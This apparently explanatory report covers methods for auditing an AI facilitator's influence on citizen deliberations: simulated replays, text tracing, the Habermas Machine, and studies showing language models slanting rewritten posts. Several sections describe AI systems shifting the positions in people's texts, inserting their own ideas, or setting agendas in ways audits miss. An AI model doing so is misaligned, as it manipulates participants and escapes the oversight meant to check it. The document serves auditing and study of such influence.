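Human readers can take the place of the simulated participants. The auditor recruits new people, randomly gives each one the transcript with either the original or the altered message, and asks the poll question. Any difference between the two groups' answers, beyond chance, comes from the message.

Because readers don't influence one another, each counts as an independent observation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, a study needs about 1,500 readers per version, compared with about 2,700 people per arm in live groups of five. But all the readers of one transcript judge the same conversation, so a conclusion about the AI's summaries in general requires many transcripts.

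This variant can't show how the altered message would have changed the rest of the discussion. If the transcript continues past that message, later speakers reply to a summary that the readers never saw. If it stops there, readers can report only their immediate reaction, and the effect may fade or grow as people argue. Readers also haven't defended a position in front of their neighbours and may not live near the street, so they may be easier to persuade than the residents were, or may pay less attention.

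### Three systems and what they simulate

Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, used COSMOS, a simulator of social media conversations, to have 30 agents with demographic and psychological profiles post and comment. They ran each conversation in two parallel versions, a factual one without moderation and a counterfactual one in which a moderator messaged agents who wrote something abusive. Both versions used the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices, so an agent who saw the same text in both wrote the same reply. The versions started to differ only when an agent remembered a moderator's message or replied to a post that had changed.

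The results show why one pair of runs is not enough. In five simulations, a standard warning changed total toxicity by −6%, +4%, −5%, −6% and +5%. An auditor with only the second pair would have concluded that the warning increased toxicity. Messages tailored to the agent's profile, with no prescribed tone, did better, reducing toxicity by 0 to 11%.

COSMOS also copies who posts, and which post they reply to, from the factual version into the counterfactual one, so neither can explain a difference between the two versions. A replay of a deliberation couldn't do the same, because a facilitator that calls on quiet members changes who speaks.

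A single altered message is the subject of Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*. They took 1,821 Reddit conversations about three families of AI models and had a language model predict whether a particular user was negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1) about the one under discussion. Then they rewrote the last message from somebody else and repeated the prediction. The average began at 0.179 and changed as follows:

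| Change to the last message | Average shift in predicted stance |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.007 |
| Fuller explanation | +0.031 |
| Extra favourable arguments | +0.080 |
| Replacement with a meme | +0.088 |

The +44.8% shift that Zhang and colleagues report from extra arguments is relative to the low starting average. In absolute terms, it is equivalent to 8 in every 100 users moving up one category. The paraphrase is the most useful part of the design for an auditor because it shows how much the predictions change when only the wording changes. Here they hardly changed on average, so the larger shifts probably reflect the new messages' content.

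The experiment tested the simulator, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that real users would have changed their minds. Even with the original messages, the predictions matched the users' stances only 78% of the time, and those stances were themselves a language model's judgments, based on the users' actual last messages.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), Li, Bianchi and colleagues altered the human's message instead and observed the AI's reply. Participants played board games with help from an AI assistant. The researchers took real messages from players, changed one feature of each, and sent both versions to the assistant with the same board and conversation history. When they turned a question about the next move into one about the previous move, the share of replies that described the board rose from 16% to 94%. Four models showed the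 same pattern.

This method needs no simulated people because only the AI responds. A city could rewrite a resident's comment supporting the closure as an equally detailed comment opposing it, then check whether the AI summarises both equally well. The test would show whether the AI treats the two sides differently, but not how that affected anyone's vote.

None of these three systems replays a deliberating group. COSMOS simulates social media, the stance audit predicts one user's view at a time, and the game experiment involves one person and one assistant. In Grisold and Schneider's simulation, members do exchange views, but only as a rating with a short explanation, and the groups don't correspond to real ones.

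### From a replay to a causal claim

Suppose an auditor wants to say that the imbalance in the AI's summary raised support for the closure by a certain number of points. The claim rests on three premises:

1. Simulated residents respond to messages as the real residents would.
2. The altered message is equivalent to the original except for the imbalance.
3. After the message, the simulated discussion develops as the real one would have.

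If all three are true, the difference between the two sets of replays is the effect of the imbalance. There is evidence against each.

### Do simulated people respond like real ones?

The most direct test with deliberating groups is Shao (2026), *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. Shao replayed 100 human discussions of the Wason card selection task, a logic puzzle about which of several cards to turn over to test a rule. Each discussion was replayed from the start, with one agent for each person, beginning with the answer that person gave before the discussion. No AI had taken part in the original discussions, so the study tested only the simulated participants.

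The agents reached full agreement far more often than the humans did. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups when the model (DeepSeek-V4-flash) ran in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Restricting the comparison to these groups matters because about a fifth of the people in the full sample never posted, and the human rate ranged from 24% to 57% depending on how a researcher counts them. Shao chose the 45-group comparison after seeing the results, but a different comparison, using the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave almost identical gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points.

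Agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, the reasoning mode still reached full agreement in 99% of groups, but 74% of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer.

Other research suggests that agents are also too agreeable in ordinary conversation. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared chats simulated by eight models with human ones. The simulated messages were more positive and more like one another, and topics raised early had a more lasting influence. This lasting influence is a particular problem for an auditor who alters an AI's opening message, because the effect of the change may last longer among agents than among people.

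Agents that agree too readily could bias a replay's estimate of the facilitator's effect in either direction. They will exaggerate the effect if they defer to whatever the facilitator writes, and hide it if they quickly settle on the same answer regardless, because both versions of the discussion will then end in the same place.

One of Shao's controls shows how much this depends on the simulator. He ran the groups again with every agent's messages hidden from the others. Making the messages visible raised full agreement by 56 points in the model's chat mode (from 31% to 87%), but by only 9 points in its reasoning mode (from 91% to 100%). An auditor who used only one mode could not tell that the other produced such a different result.

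Agents can also change their minds without anyone influencing them. In the simulated Shin-Kori panel, agents' opinions shifted almost as much when they wrote monologues in isolation as when they debated. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* reports a similar pattern in controlled experiments. Hiding the other agents' contributions made little difference, but opinions shifted much less when agents only restated their starting positions. If writing new arguments shifts agents' opinions, a replay may show large changes that have little to do with the AI's message.

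Simulated participants can also change their opinions too much. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) used the before-and-after design of deliberative polling and found that the opinions of agents running on Gemini, Claude and Llama changed five to seven times as much as people's did. *DEBATE*, which matched simulated participants to real ones in 697 four-person groups, found that the simulated participants were too sensitive to their peers' opinions.

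The direction of the error may depend on the question. Shao also replayed five classroom discussions, involving 20 people in total, about the ethics of using AI in hiring. There the agents changed their opinions less than the students did and converged too little. The sample is tiny, but deciding whether to close a street is more like the hiring question than a logic puzzle, so an auditor can't assume that simulated residents will agree too much and correct the results for it.

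Language models tend to favour their own writing, although Fidone and colleagues note that nobody knows how far this applies when a model plays a role. If the same model plays both the facilitator and the residents, the simulated residents may find its summaries more convincing than real people would. Using a model from a different developer for the residents reduces this risk.

### Are the two messages otherwise equivalent?

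One feature of a message is difficult to change without changing others. In the stance audit, adding arguments also made the emotional tone of messages more moderate in about 80% of cases, so the change in tone may explain part of the shift in predicted stance. Three people checked whether 540 of the rewritten messages followed the instructions, fitted the conversation and kept to the same subject, but a message can pass these checks and still differ in tone.

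Even a very small edit can change more than one thing. Li and colleagues changed "Would a7 be a good move now?" to "What would be a good move now?" to see whether the assistant would answer directly more often. The rate of direct answers rose from 46% to 94%. But the edit also removed the player's own suggestion, so the two messages differ in content as well as in question type.

For the street closure, a balanced summary might be longer than the original, name different residents, or end with an invitation to speak that the original lacked. An auditor can have several people write balanced versions independently and check whether the results are similar. The alternatives should include a paraphrase of the original. If the paraphrase shifts support by 3 points, a 4-point shift from the balanced version is little evidence of the effect of balance.

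### Do the later turns stay faithful?

Small errors accumulate when agents respond to one another. If each simulated turn lowered average support by 0.2 points too much, the error after 20 turns would be 4 points. *DEBATE* therefore separates two tasks. In one, an agent predicts a person's next message from the real conversation so far. In the other, the agents continue the conversation from their own earlier messages, as they must in a replay.

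Simulated participants are also less likely to stay silent. About 20% of the people in Shao's sample never posted, compared with 0.2% of the agents, although the agents were free to pass. A replay could therefore hide the effect of a facilitator that mainly brings quiet members into the discussion, because so few agents are quiet. Bian and colleagues found that simulated chats became more repetitive over their first 30 turns, so a longer replay is likely to be less realistic.

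Simulated participants can match the style of human messages and still behave differently. Before altering single messages, Li and colleagues simulated 270 complete conversations between players and the assistant. Adding examples of real messages to the agents' instructions raised the similarity in style between simulated and human messages from 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 would be identical. But thinking aloud was associated with fewer direct answers from the assistant among human players and with more among simulated players. The researchers therefore didn't rely on the complete simulations to show cause and effect.

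A replay is also based only on what is in the record. If a resident kept quiet because the AI had already made her point, nothing in the record prompts her agent to make it once the AI's message is gone, so the replay will overstate the AI's effect.

The auditor can limit these errors by regenerating only a few turns and polling the agents immediately afterwards. This estimates the message's short-term effect, which may differ considerably from its effect on the final vote.

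### When the replay's error is as large as the effect

Suppose the panel on the street closure ended at 62% support, with 60% needed to pass. The auditor replays every group's discussion from the AI's opening summary, using both the original wording and a balanced version, enough times to make chance variation negligible.

| | Support for the closure |
|---|---|
| Real panel | 62% |
| Replays with the original summary | 58% |
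| Replays with the balanced summary | 54% |

The apparent effect of the imbalance is 58 − 54 = 4 points. This is no larger than the simulation's known error, because the replays with the original summary should have reproduced the real result but missed it by 4 points.

This error does not prove that the effect is wrong. If the replays with the balanced summary are also 4 points too low, the errors cancel and the effect really is 4 points. The difficulty is that nobody can check, because no real panel met with the balanced summary. Different assumptions about that unknown error lead to very different conclusions:

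| Error in the replays with the balanced summary | Real support with a balanced summary | Effect of the imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 8 points |
| 4 points too low | 58% | 4 points |
| 8 points too low | 62% | 0 points |

In the bottom row, the closure would have passed even with a balanced summary. In the other two rows, a balanced summary would have kept the street open to traffic. The replays do not show which row is correct, and running more of them would not either.

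The simulated panels also vote against the closure under both summaries, but the real panel approved it. An auditor who looked only at the decisions would conclude that the summary changed nothing, which is true in only one of the three cases.

### Calibration on held-out human groups

An auditor calibrates a simulator by replaying human groups whose results are known and measuring the errors. The simplest version uses unaltered records. If replays of many groups come out 4 points too low on average, the auditor can add 4 points to later results. The variation in the errors shows how uncertain any one result is.

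This corrects the level of support but not necessarily the effect of a message. On a question where people rarely change their minds, agents that always repeat their opening opinions would predict the final vote very well, but every altered message would appear to have no effect.

To calibrate the simulated effect, auditors need data from human groups that received different AI messages, or from some groups with the AI and some without it. Suppose a randomised experiment finds that an unbalanced summary raises support by 5 points among people, while replays of the same groups show a rise of 15. The simulation then exaggerates the effect threefold, so the best estimate of the real effect behind the 4-point result above is about 1.3 points.

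The groups used for this check must be *held out*, meaning that nobody used them to build or adjust the agents. Otherwise the simulation may match them because it was fitted to their peculiarities. Shao had records of 500 groups and used 400 to adjust how often simulated groups improved their answers. In the 100 held-out groups, 61% of the chat-mode simulations improved, compared with 41% of the human groups, and the error in consensus was much larger. A simulator adjusted for one outcome can be far off on another, so an auditor has to check the particular outcome that matters.

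Testing on held-out groups does not help if the task was already in the model's original training data. In reasoning mode, 84% of Shao's simulated groups agreed on the correct answer to the familiar puzzle, but only 25% did after he changed the words on the cards. This drop doesn't prove that the model had memorised the answer, but an auditor should still prefer recent, unpublished discussions, because the results of a well-known one may be in the model's training data.

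Further training on human conversations can make agents more realistic. *DEBATE* trained three small models on messages from some of the groups, then tested them on groups and topics left out of the training. The training reduced the simulated groups' excessive convergence, but the agents' opinions still changed differently from people's, and opinion change is what an audit needs to measure. The human discussions also had no AI facilitator, so they can't show whether the agents respond to one realistically.

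Calibrating an effect takes as many human groups as measuring it directly, so it is worth doing only if the city plans to reuse the simulator, for instance to screen hundreds of messages from later meetings and pick out a few to test on human readers. The calibration holds for similar questions, participants and models. As Shao points out, a company can change a model it hosts, and the auditor would then have to calibrate again.

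## Tracing the text of the final statement

When a deliberation ends in a written statement, an auditor can look for the AI's influence by tracing which contributions the statement's wording or content came from. Most of this text tracing needs no simulated residents, because the statement and the discussion are both on record. But knowing who supplied a sentence is not enough to determine the AI's effect on the outcome.

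### Four methods and what they detect

*Edit logs* record every version of a document, with the author and time of each change. They are the most direct evidence of deletions. If an AI drafter cut a reservation about disabled parking between the second and third drafts, the log would show the cut even though the final text would not. The log lists whoever entered a sentence as its author, so a resident who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph will appear to have written it. If the drafter is an AI, the organisers should also keep its instructions and any drafts it generated that nobody saw.

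*Phrase matching* finds runs of words that the statement shares with the discussion. A simple version takes every sequence of five consecutive words in the statement and calculates the share that somebody had already used. This detects copying and light editing but misses thorough paraphrasing. It also produces false matches, because a stock phrase such as "the people who live and work here" may appear in the briefing papers, the AI's summary and several residents' comments.

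*Embeddings* match texts by meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Comparing embeddings can link a comment to a paraphrase that shares none of its words. It may also give a very high score to "closing the street will help the shops" and "closing the street will hurt the shops", because both sentences are about the same subject.

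*Regeneration* is possible when an AI wrote the statement. The auditor runs the drafter again with one person's input left out:

person's contribution = average score with everyone's input − average score without hers.

The score can be anything measurable, such as whether the statement mentions disabled access. As with replays, the auditor needs to average over many runs. If two residents made the same point, leaving out either comment may change nothing, so the auditor should also try leaving out both. These tests measure how the AI used people's input. To measure the drafter's influence, the auditor has to keep everyone's input and change the drafter, for example by giving the same comments to another model or to a human writer.

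### Where the methods mislead

Suppose Carla, one of the residents discussing the shopping street, writes, "My dad walks with a stick. He'd never make it from the car park." The AI's final statement includes the sentence "Any closure should preserve access for people with limited mobility." The edit log lists the AI as the author of this sentence, and phrase matching finds no overlap with Carla's comment. But two other tests show that the AI was putting Carla's idea into its own words. The embeddings of the comment and the sentence are close, and when the auditor regenerates the statement 20 times with her comment and 20 times without it, the sentence appears 19 times with the comment and only twice without it.

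In another group, the AI chair opens by asking, "Which hours should the street be closed to cars?" David replies, "Ten till six, with deliveries before ten," and the group adopts his words as its statement. Every method now points to David:

| Method | Sentence about mobility | Sentence about hours |
|---|---|---|
| Edit log | The AI typed it | David typed it |
| Phrase matching | No match | Complete match with David |
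| Embeddings | Close to Carla's comment | Identical to David's comment |
| Leaving out the resident's comment | Sentence nearly always disappears | Sentence disappears |

Yet the AI may have influenced David's group far more. Its question assumed that the street would close, and nobody discussed whether it should. An auditor who counted the AI's words would find much influence in Carla's group and none in David's. To detect the question's effect, the auditor has to change the question, either by randomly assigning different questions to different groups or by replaying the discussion with a new one. The restated proposals in the charity experiment raise a similar problem, because a human wrote each proposal but the AI chose which ones to repeat.

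### The Habermas Machine

The most extensive use of text tracing on deliberations comes from Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The experiments took place in 2023 and used versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, so the results come from a system several generations old.

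Groups of about five people, who never spoke to each other directly, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member had five minutes to write a private opinion, which averaged 65 words. The machine wrote several group statements from these opinions, and the members rated and ranked them. Each member then wrote a private critique of the winning statement, and the machine wrote revised versions, which the members ranked. Finally, members chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

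One model generated candidate statements, and a smaller reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings in what *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) calls a "simulated election". As *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains, each of the four simulated elections had 16 candidates, and the members ranked the four winners. The system had therefore discarded 60 of the 64 candidates before anyone saw them. An auditor with access to all 64 could check whether a slant was present in the candidates or entered when the reward model chose among them.

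In a separate test, one member of each six-person group acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's, earning a bonus if the group preferred it. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

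#### Agreement within groups

The researchers measured group agreement as the share of members on one side of a question minus the share on the other. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and a group split four to one scores 60. Across three sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, or about 8 on average. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person switching to the majority side adds 40 points, so an average rise of 8 is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

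Reading other members' opinions is unlikely to have been enough to produce the rise in agreement. Tessler and colleagues tested this with another 372 people, who read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statements. Agreement in these groups did not change (−0.5 points, with a standard error of 1).

The comparison does not isolate the AI's effect. The researchers recruited the comparison group separately, so people were not randomly assigned to use the machine. The comparison group also had no critique phase and no shared text to vote on, both of which a human mediator could have provided. In an exploratory analysis, agreement rose by a similar amount in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. But group members in those rounds had also read a statement by the machine, so the analysis does not isolate the effect of human mediation either. Still, Tessler and colleagues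 suggest that the convergence may come from the mediation process rather than from anything specific to the AI.

A further experiment used regeneration. After 245 people had written critiques, they ranked revised statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They preferred the statements that took the critiques into account, which shows that members' input affected the text in ways they valued. The researchers left out everyone's critiques at once, so the experiment does not show whose critiques mattered.

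### Position scores and minority weights

Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to measure where each text stood between the two sides of a question. For each question, they embedded a sentence that agreed, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes," and one that disagreed. The line between the two vectors runs from one side of the question to the other. A text's position score is the point on that line closest to the text's own vector. With the disagreeing sentence at 0 and the agreeing sentence at 1, the formula is

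position score = (x − n) · (y − n) / |y − n|²,

where x is the vector for the text, n for the disagreeing sentence and y for the agreeing one. Real vectors in the study had 768 numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If n is (1, 1), y is (4, 5) and x is (3, 2), then x − n is (2, 1) and y − n is (3, 4). The score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/(3² + 4²) = 10/25 = 0.4, slightly on the "disagree" side of the midpoint.

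Members' position scores correlated at 0.64 with the ratings they gave before the discussion. The scores therefore partly reflect people's views, but they explain only about 41% of the variation in the ratings. They are more reliable when averaged over many texts than when used to judge one person's paragraph.

The group statement scored between the group's most opposed and most favourable members in 96% of cases. This is a weak test of fairness. If five members' opinions score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a statement scoring 0.2 or 0.8 would still pass.

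The researchers also estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority. They treated the statement's score as a weighted average of the members' scores. On average, 29% of members were in the minority. The minority's weight matched that share in the initial statements, at 0.29, and rose to 0.36 in the revised ones. For example, if the majority's scores average 0.80 and the minority's average 0.30, a minority weight of 0.29 gives the statement a score of 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.30 = 0.655. A weight of 0.36 gives it 0.62. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appealed to the majority, which prompted critiques from the minority, and that the machine then revised the statement towards the critics' views.

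These weights are good evidence that the machine did not ignore minorities on average. They cannot show that it was neutral between the two sides of a question, because a mixture of members' opinions has no separate term for the AI. If the AI adds a slant of its own, the calculation attributes it to the members. In the following example, the AI pushes every statement 0.035 towards "disagree":

| | Majority | Minority | Proportionate statement | Actual statement | Apparent minority weight |
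|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority opposes the proposal | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.655 | 0.620 | 0.36 |
| Minority supports the proposal | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.445 | 0.410 | 0.22 |

The apparent weights average 0.29, the same as the minority's true share, even though the AI has slanted both statements. To detect the slant, an auditor would have to calculate the weights separately for groups where the minority supports the proposal and groups where it opposes it.

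A statement may also move towards the minority's position without including its reasons, for example by adding that "some residents have concerns" but not saying what they are. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) came closer to measuring this kind of loss. Participants indicated whether they considered their own opinion a minority view, and the researchers scored how well AI summaries of 1,000 opinions represented each person. Every model they tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. A city therefore can't assume that any AI drafter will treat minorities as the Habermas Machine did. The finding doesn't contradict the Habermas Machine's weights, because the task was much larger and coverage of a person's opinion is different from a position on a line.

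### The test for AI bias

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions, but views on Brexit did not move. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

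Such shifts could come from good arguments that occurred to people in every group, or from a slant in the AI that mediated every group. The assembly had no AI-free groups to help distinguish these explanations, so Tessler and colleagues calculated the share of the machine's statements in each discussion that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. They then tested whether this share predicted the proportion of members who moved towards agreeing. The estimated slope was b = 0.11 (standard error 0.07, p = 0.152). They interpret this as evidence against AI bias driving the shifts, and in their summary they make the stronger claim that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI".

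The result does not justify that claim. An approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.07, or −0.03 to 0.25, which includes both zero and effects large enough to matter. If both quantities run from 0 to 1, as their definitions suggest, the upper end means that 25 percentage points more members would move towards agreeing if all the statements leaned that way than if none did. If all the statements on asylum had leaned towards agreement instead of being evenly divided, the upper end would account for 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 points of movement, about as much as the observed 12-point rise in support, and the central estimate would account for 5.5 points. These comparisons are rough, because the proportion of people who move isn't the same as the net change in support. With a standard error of 0.07, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a slope only if the true value were about 0.20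 or higher.

A slant that all the groups on a question share is even harder for this test to detect. Suppose 80% of the machine's statements about prisons leaned towards agreement in every group, and this persuaded one extra member in ten in each. Neither the lean nor its effect would differ between groups, so the test couldn't estimate a slope from those groups alone, just as it couldn't if a single facilitator led every group. The only other evidence would be differences between questions. There are only nine questions, and people may be easier to persuade about prisons than about Brexit for reasons unrelated to the AI.

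Using the median could also hide part of a real effect. Suppose five members' opinions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The median is 0.7 but the average is 0.54, so a proportionate statement counts as leaning towards "disagree". Members tended to move towards the majority, so in a group like this the statement would often lean one way while members moved the other, which would lower the slope. Errors in the position scores would also tend to flatten the slope.

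An auditor could test for a shared slant by giving the machine mirror-image inputs, in which an equally strong opposite opinion replaces each member's opinion. If the original statement scores p and the mirrored one scores p′, a neutral drafter should give p + p′ = 1. The slant is

s = (p + p′ − 1)/2.

Scores of 0.62 and 0.46 for a group's statement and its mirror image would imply a slant of 0.04 towards "agree". Because each statement is compared with its own mirror image, this method can detect a slant even when it is the same in every group. However, the mirrored opinions must be as detailed and persuasive as the originals, which is hard to ensure, and the method measures slant in the text, not the text's effect on people. Groups discussing the same nine questions without AI would give more direct evidence of that effect.

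### The designers' case and their critics

Tessler and colleagues have a reasonable case that the machine did not simply impose a view. Every member's predicted ranking counted equally, the members themselves chose among the finalists, and the revised statements gave the minority's views more than their proportional weight. Independent readers judged the machine's statements less likely than the human mediators' to reflect the writer's own opinion, but saw no difference in whether the two were fair summaries. The researchers also acknowledge that the machine can't check facts and should be part of a larger process with carefully chosen participants.

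Several critics object to assumptions built into the machine. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that a language model generated the questions from the designers' examples, and the designers then removed questions they thought might provoke offensive comments. The AI and its designers therefore set the agenda. One example question was about whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, which may suggest that taxes have already risen a lot. As in David's case, but on a larger scale, no analysis of the final statements would reveal the effect of the wording. Palomo Hernández accepts that people could use the machine with their own questions, so the objection applies more to the experiments than to the system.

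He also argues that a machine designed to produce agreement leaves no room for a discussion to end in irreconcilable positions. Tessler and colleagues had already argued that a group statement can express a range of views, and that members may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. This answers only part of the objection, because a ranking always has a winner, even if everyone dislikes all the options. An auditor should therefore report which statement won and how strongly members endorsed it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related argument by Volpe, who holds that Habermas treated openness to consensus as a precondition for discussion rather than its goal.

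Members' approval may also be a poor sign of what happened in their minds. In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra asks whether the machine finds a compromise in wording but leaves the underlying tensions unresolved. He adds that people who think of an AI as neutral may examine its statements less critically. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the evidence is "underdetermined": members may have reasoned their way to common ground, or the machine may have found a framing that everyone could accept. The second possibility is plausible because the system's drafting model learned from statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

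The rise in agreement on the underlying questions is some evidence that members really changed their minds, since they rated those questions separately from the statements. But it doesn't show that they changed their minds for reasons they had considered. *The Deliberative Deficit* recommends an evaluation like the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who agree about the considerations also agree about the conclusions. If a well-chosen framing had only hidden their differences, members might endorse the same policy while still disagreeing about the considerations behind it.

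The machine can also add its own ideas. In one published example about compulsory voting, the winning statement proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways to increase turnout, which no participant had suggested. Embeddings would place this between the two sides, as a fair compromise. Only comparing the statement with the participants' individual opinions would show that the idea came from the AI.

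### Slant introduced by rewriting

An AI can shift the position a text expresses even when it is asked only to polish the text. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models human-written arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to turn the arguments into posts or improve the existing posts, while preserving the author's voice and meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using five classifiers that compared its embedding with those of texts already labelled for or against. A model's slant on a topic is the average score after rewriting minus the average score before.

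In the main analysis of improved posts, Google's gemma-3-12b-it consistently shifted texts against atheism and in favour on every other topic. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though in a few cases the slant was not statistically significant. The samples contained equal numbers of posts for and against, so a model that merely made every post more forceful would have produced an average shift near zero. Tsirtsis and colleagues also left out rewritten posts that had switched sides, reasoning that users would notice and reject them, so the measured shifts came from changes that an author might well accept.

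Since nearly all the shifts were towards "in favour", part of the effect might be a change of tone. If AI writing is generally more positive and the classifiers associate positive language with support, the scores would rise without any change in the author's position. The result for atheism is evidence that tone is not the whole explanation. When the researchers added ideological viewpoints to the instructions, the scores also moved in the expected directions, which shows that they respond to ideology but does not rule out an effect of tone. Asking human readers to judge a sample of the original and rewritten posts would help to separate changes in tone from changes in position.

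Asking a model for its opinion would not adequately replace this test, because the opinions that the models expressed directly correlated at only 0.41 with the slants they introduced. For example, the models expressed a positive opinion of atheism but tended to push other people's posts against it.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) also found that light editing changes meaning. Models revised essays that people wrote in 2021, and the meaning changed significantly even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examined how readers perceive such texts, using 2.9 million ratings of 10,008 paragraphs of political opinion. The study also used these ratings to train models that steer AI writing away from distorting the author's stance, and tested whether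 users would still like the results.

In a deliberation, an AI might tidy up residents' comments before the rest of the group reads them. A small slant could then build up, because people respond to the altered comments and the AI rewrites their responses too. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this mathematically. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, with weight λ, and the rewritten opinions of others. Rewriting keeps a share m of each opinion and pulls the rest towards the AI's own neutral point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the group, then

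long-run shift = (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × shift from a single rewrite.

With λ at 0.3 and m at 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9. If average support is 50 out of 100 and the AI's neutral point is 70, one rewrite shifts the average by 2 points and the long-run shift is 3.8 points. In simulations on the structure of a real Twitter network, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. No people took part in these simulations, and a panel that meets for an afternoon may not have time for much of this amplification to build up.

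The same researchers also traced a slant to one instruction. They reproduced a feature of the social network X, in which the AI model Grok adds context to users' posts, and applied it to 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's claims echoed the anti-abortion posts 24 percentage points more often than the others. The researchers then removed the feature's four guidelines one at a time. When they removed the guideline to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the imbalance was no longer statistically significant. Another language model classified the claims, so its errors could affect the exact figures. An auditor could test an AI drafter the same way, leaving out instructions instead of residents' comments. This would show whether a slant came from an instruction that the organisers can change.

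### Joint review in the Israeli-Palestinian dialogues

Organisers can also have people from each side check an AI's drafts before anyone votes on them. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate dialogues, and then all three groups took part in a joint one.

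Participants wrote short statements and voted on one another's. An algorithm filled in the votes that participants had not had time to cast and selected statements with support across the divided groups. One of its criteria was the lowest level of agreement in any group, so a statement with 95%, 90% and 60% support in three groups would score 60% on that criterion. Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series then condensed the selected statements, with instructions to preserve the participants' words and phrases.

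Experts in the local languages then compared the AI's drafts with the original statements, and the organisers revised the drafts until representatives of all sides considered them fair. Israeli and Palestinian reviewers also jointly approved the questions at the start and the results at the end. This review of the questions matters because it covers the kind of influence that text tracing missed in David's group. All participants voted on the statements, and the votes were counted without AI.

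The organisers also let native speakers choose how to set up the AI. The speakers compared results from versions with instructions and examples in English, Hebrew or Arabic, without knowing which version had produced them. In every case they preferred the version that used their own language.

Human discussion also clarified meanings that a similarity score might not have captured. One draft from the Israeli Jewish dialogue described "justification" of the 7 October 2023 attack as unacceptable. In the later discussion, some people worried that this would rule out any account of why the attack happened. They agreed that "justification" meant claiming that the attack was morally right, and that explaining its causes was acceptable.

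The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in every group, and five messages to people in the region, each with at least 84%. Konya and colleagues call this a case study and do not claim to have measured the effect of any single step. Participants accepted the statements in the final vote, but they might also have accepted quite different ones. The researchers note that selecting for agreement tends to favour bland statements over concrete ones. Nobody checked the machine translations that participants read during the live sessions, so translation errors could have affected the votes that determined what the AI condensed.

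Reviewers who see only the AI's drafts may not notice what is missing. Organisers can reduce this risk by also showing them the participants' statements that have no close match in any draft. Organisers can use embeddings to find these statements automatically, and representatives of each side can then decide whether the AI left out anything important.

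## How large a shift would count as capture

An auditor who has measured how far an AI moved a panel still has to judge whether that was too far. *Capture* is influence so large, or so consistently directed, that nobody can still credit the outcome to the human participants. The word comes from the study of regulation, where an industry captures the agency that supervises it by gaining control of the agency's decisions. A captured panel might look normal from the outside, because the residents would still talk, vote and approve the final statement.

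A brief search found no deliberation practitioners or standards bodies proposing a numerical limit on AI influence, though it did not cover the standards bodies' own documents. The lack of a limit would not be surprising, since Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. For now, a city has to choose its own test for capture.

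### Four candidate tests

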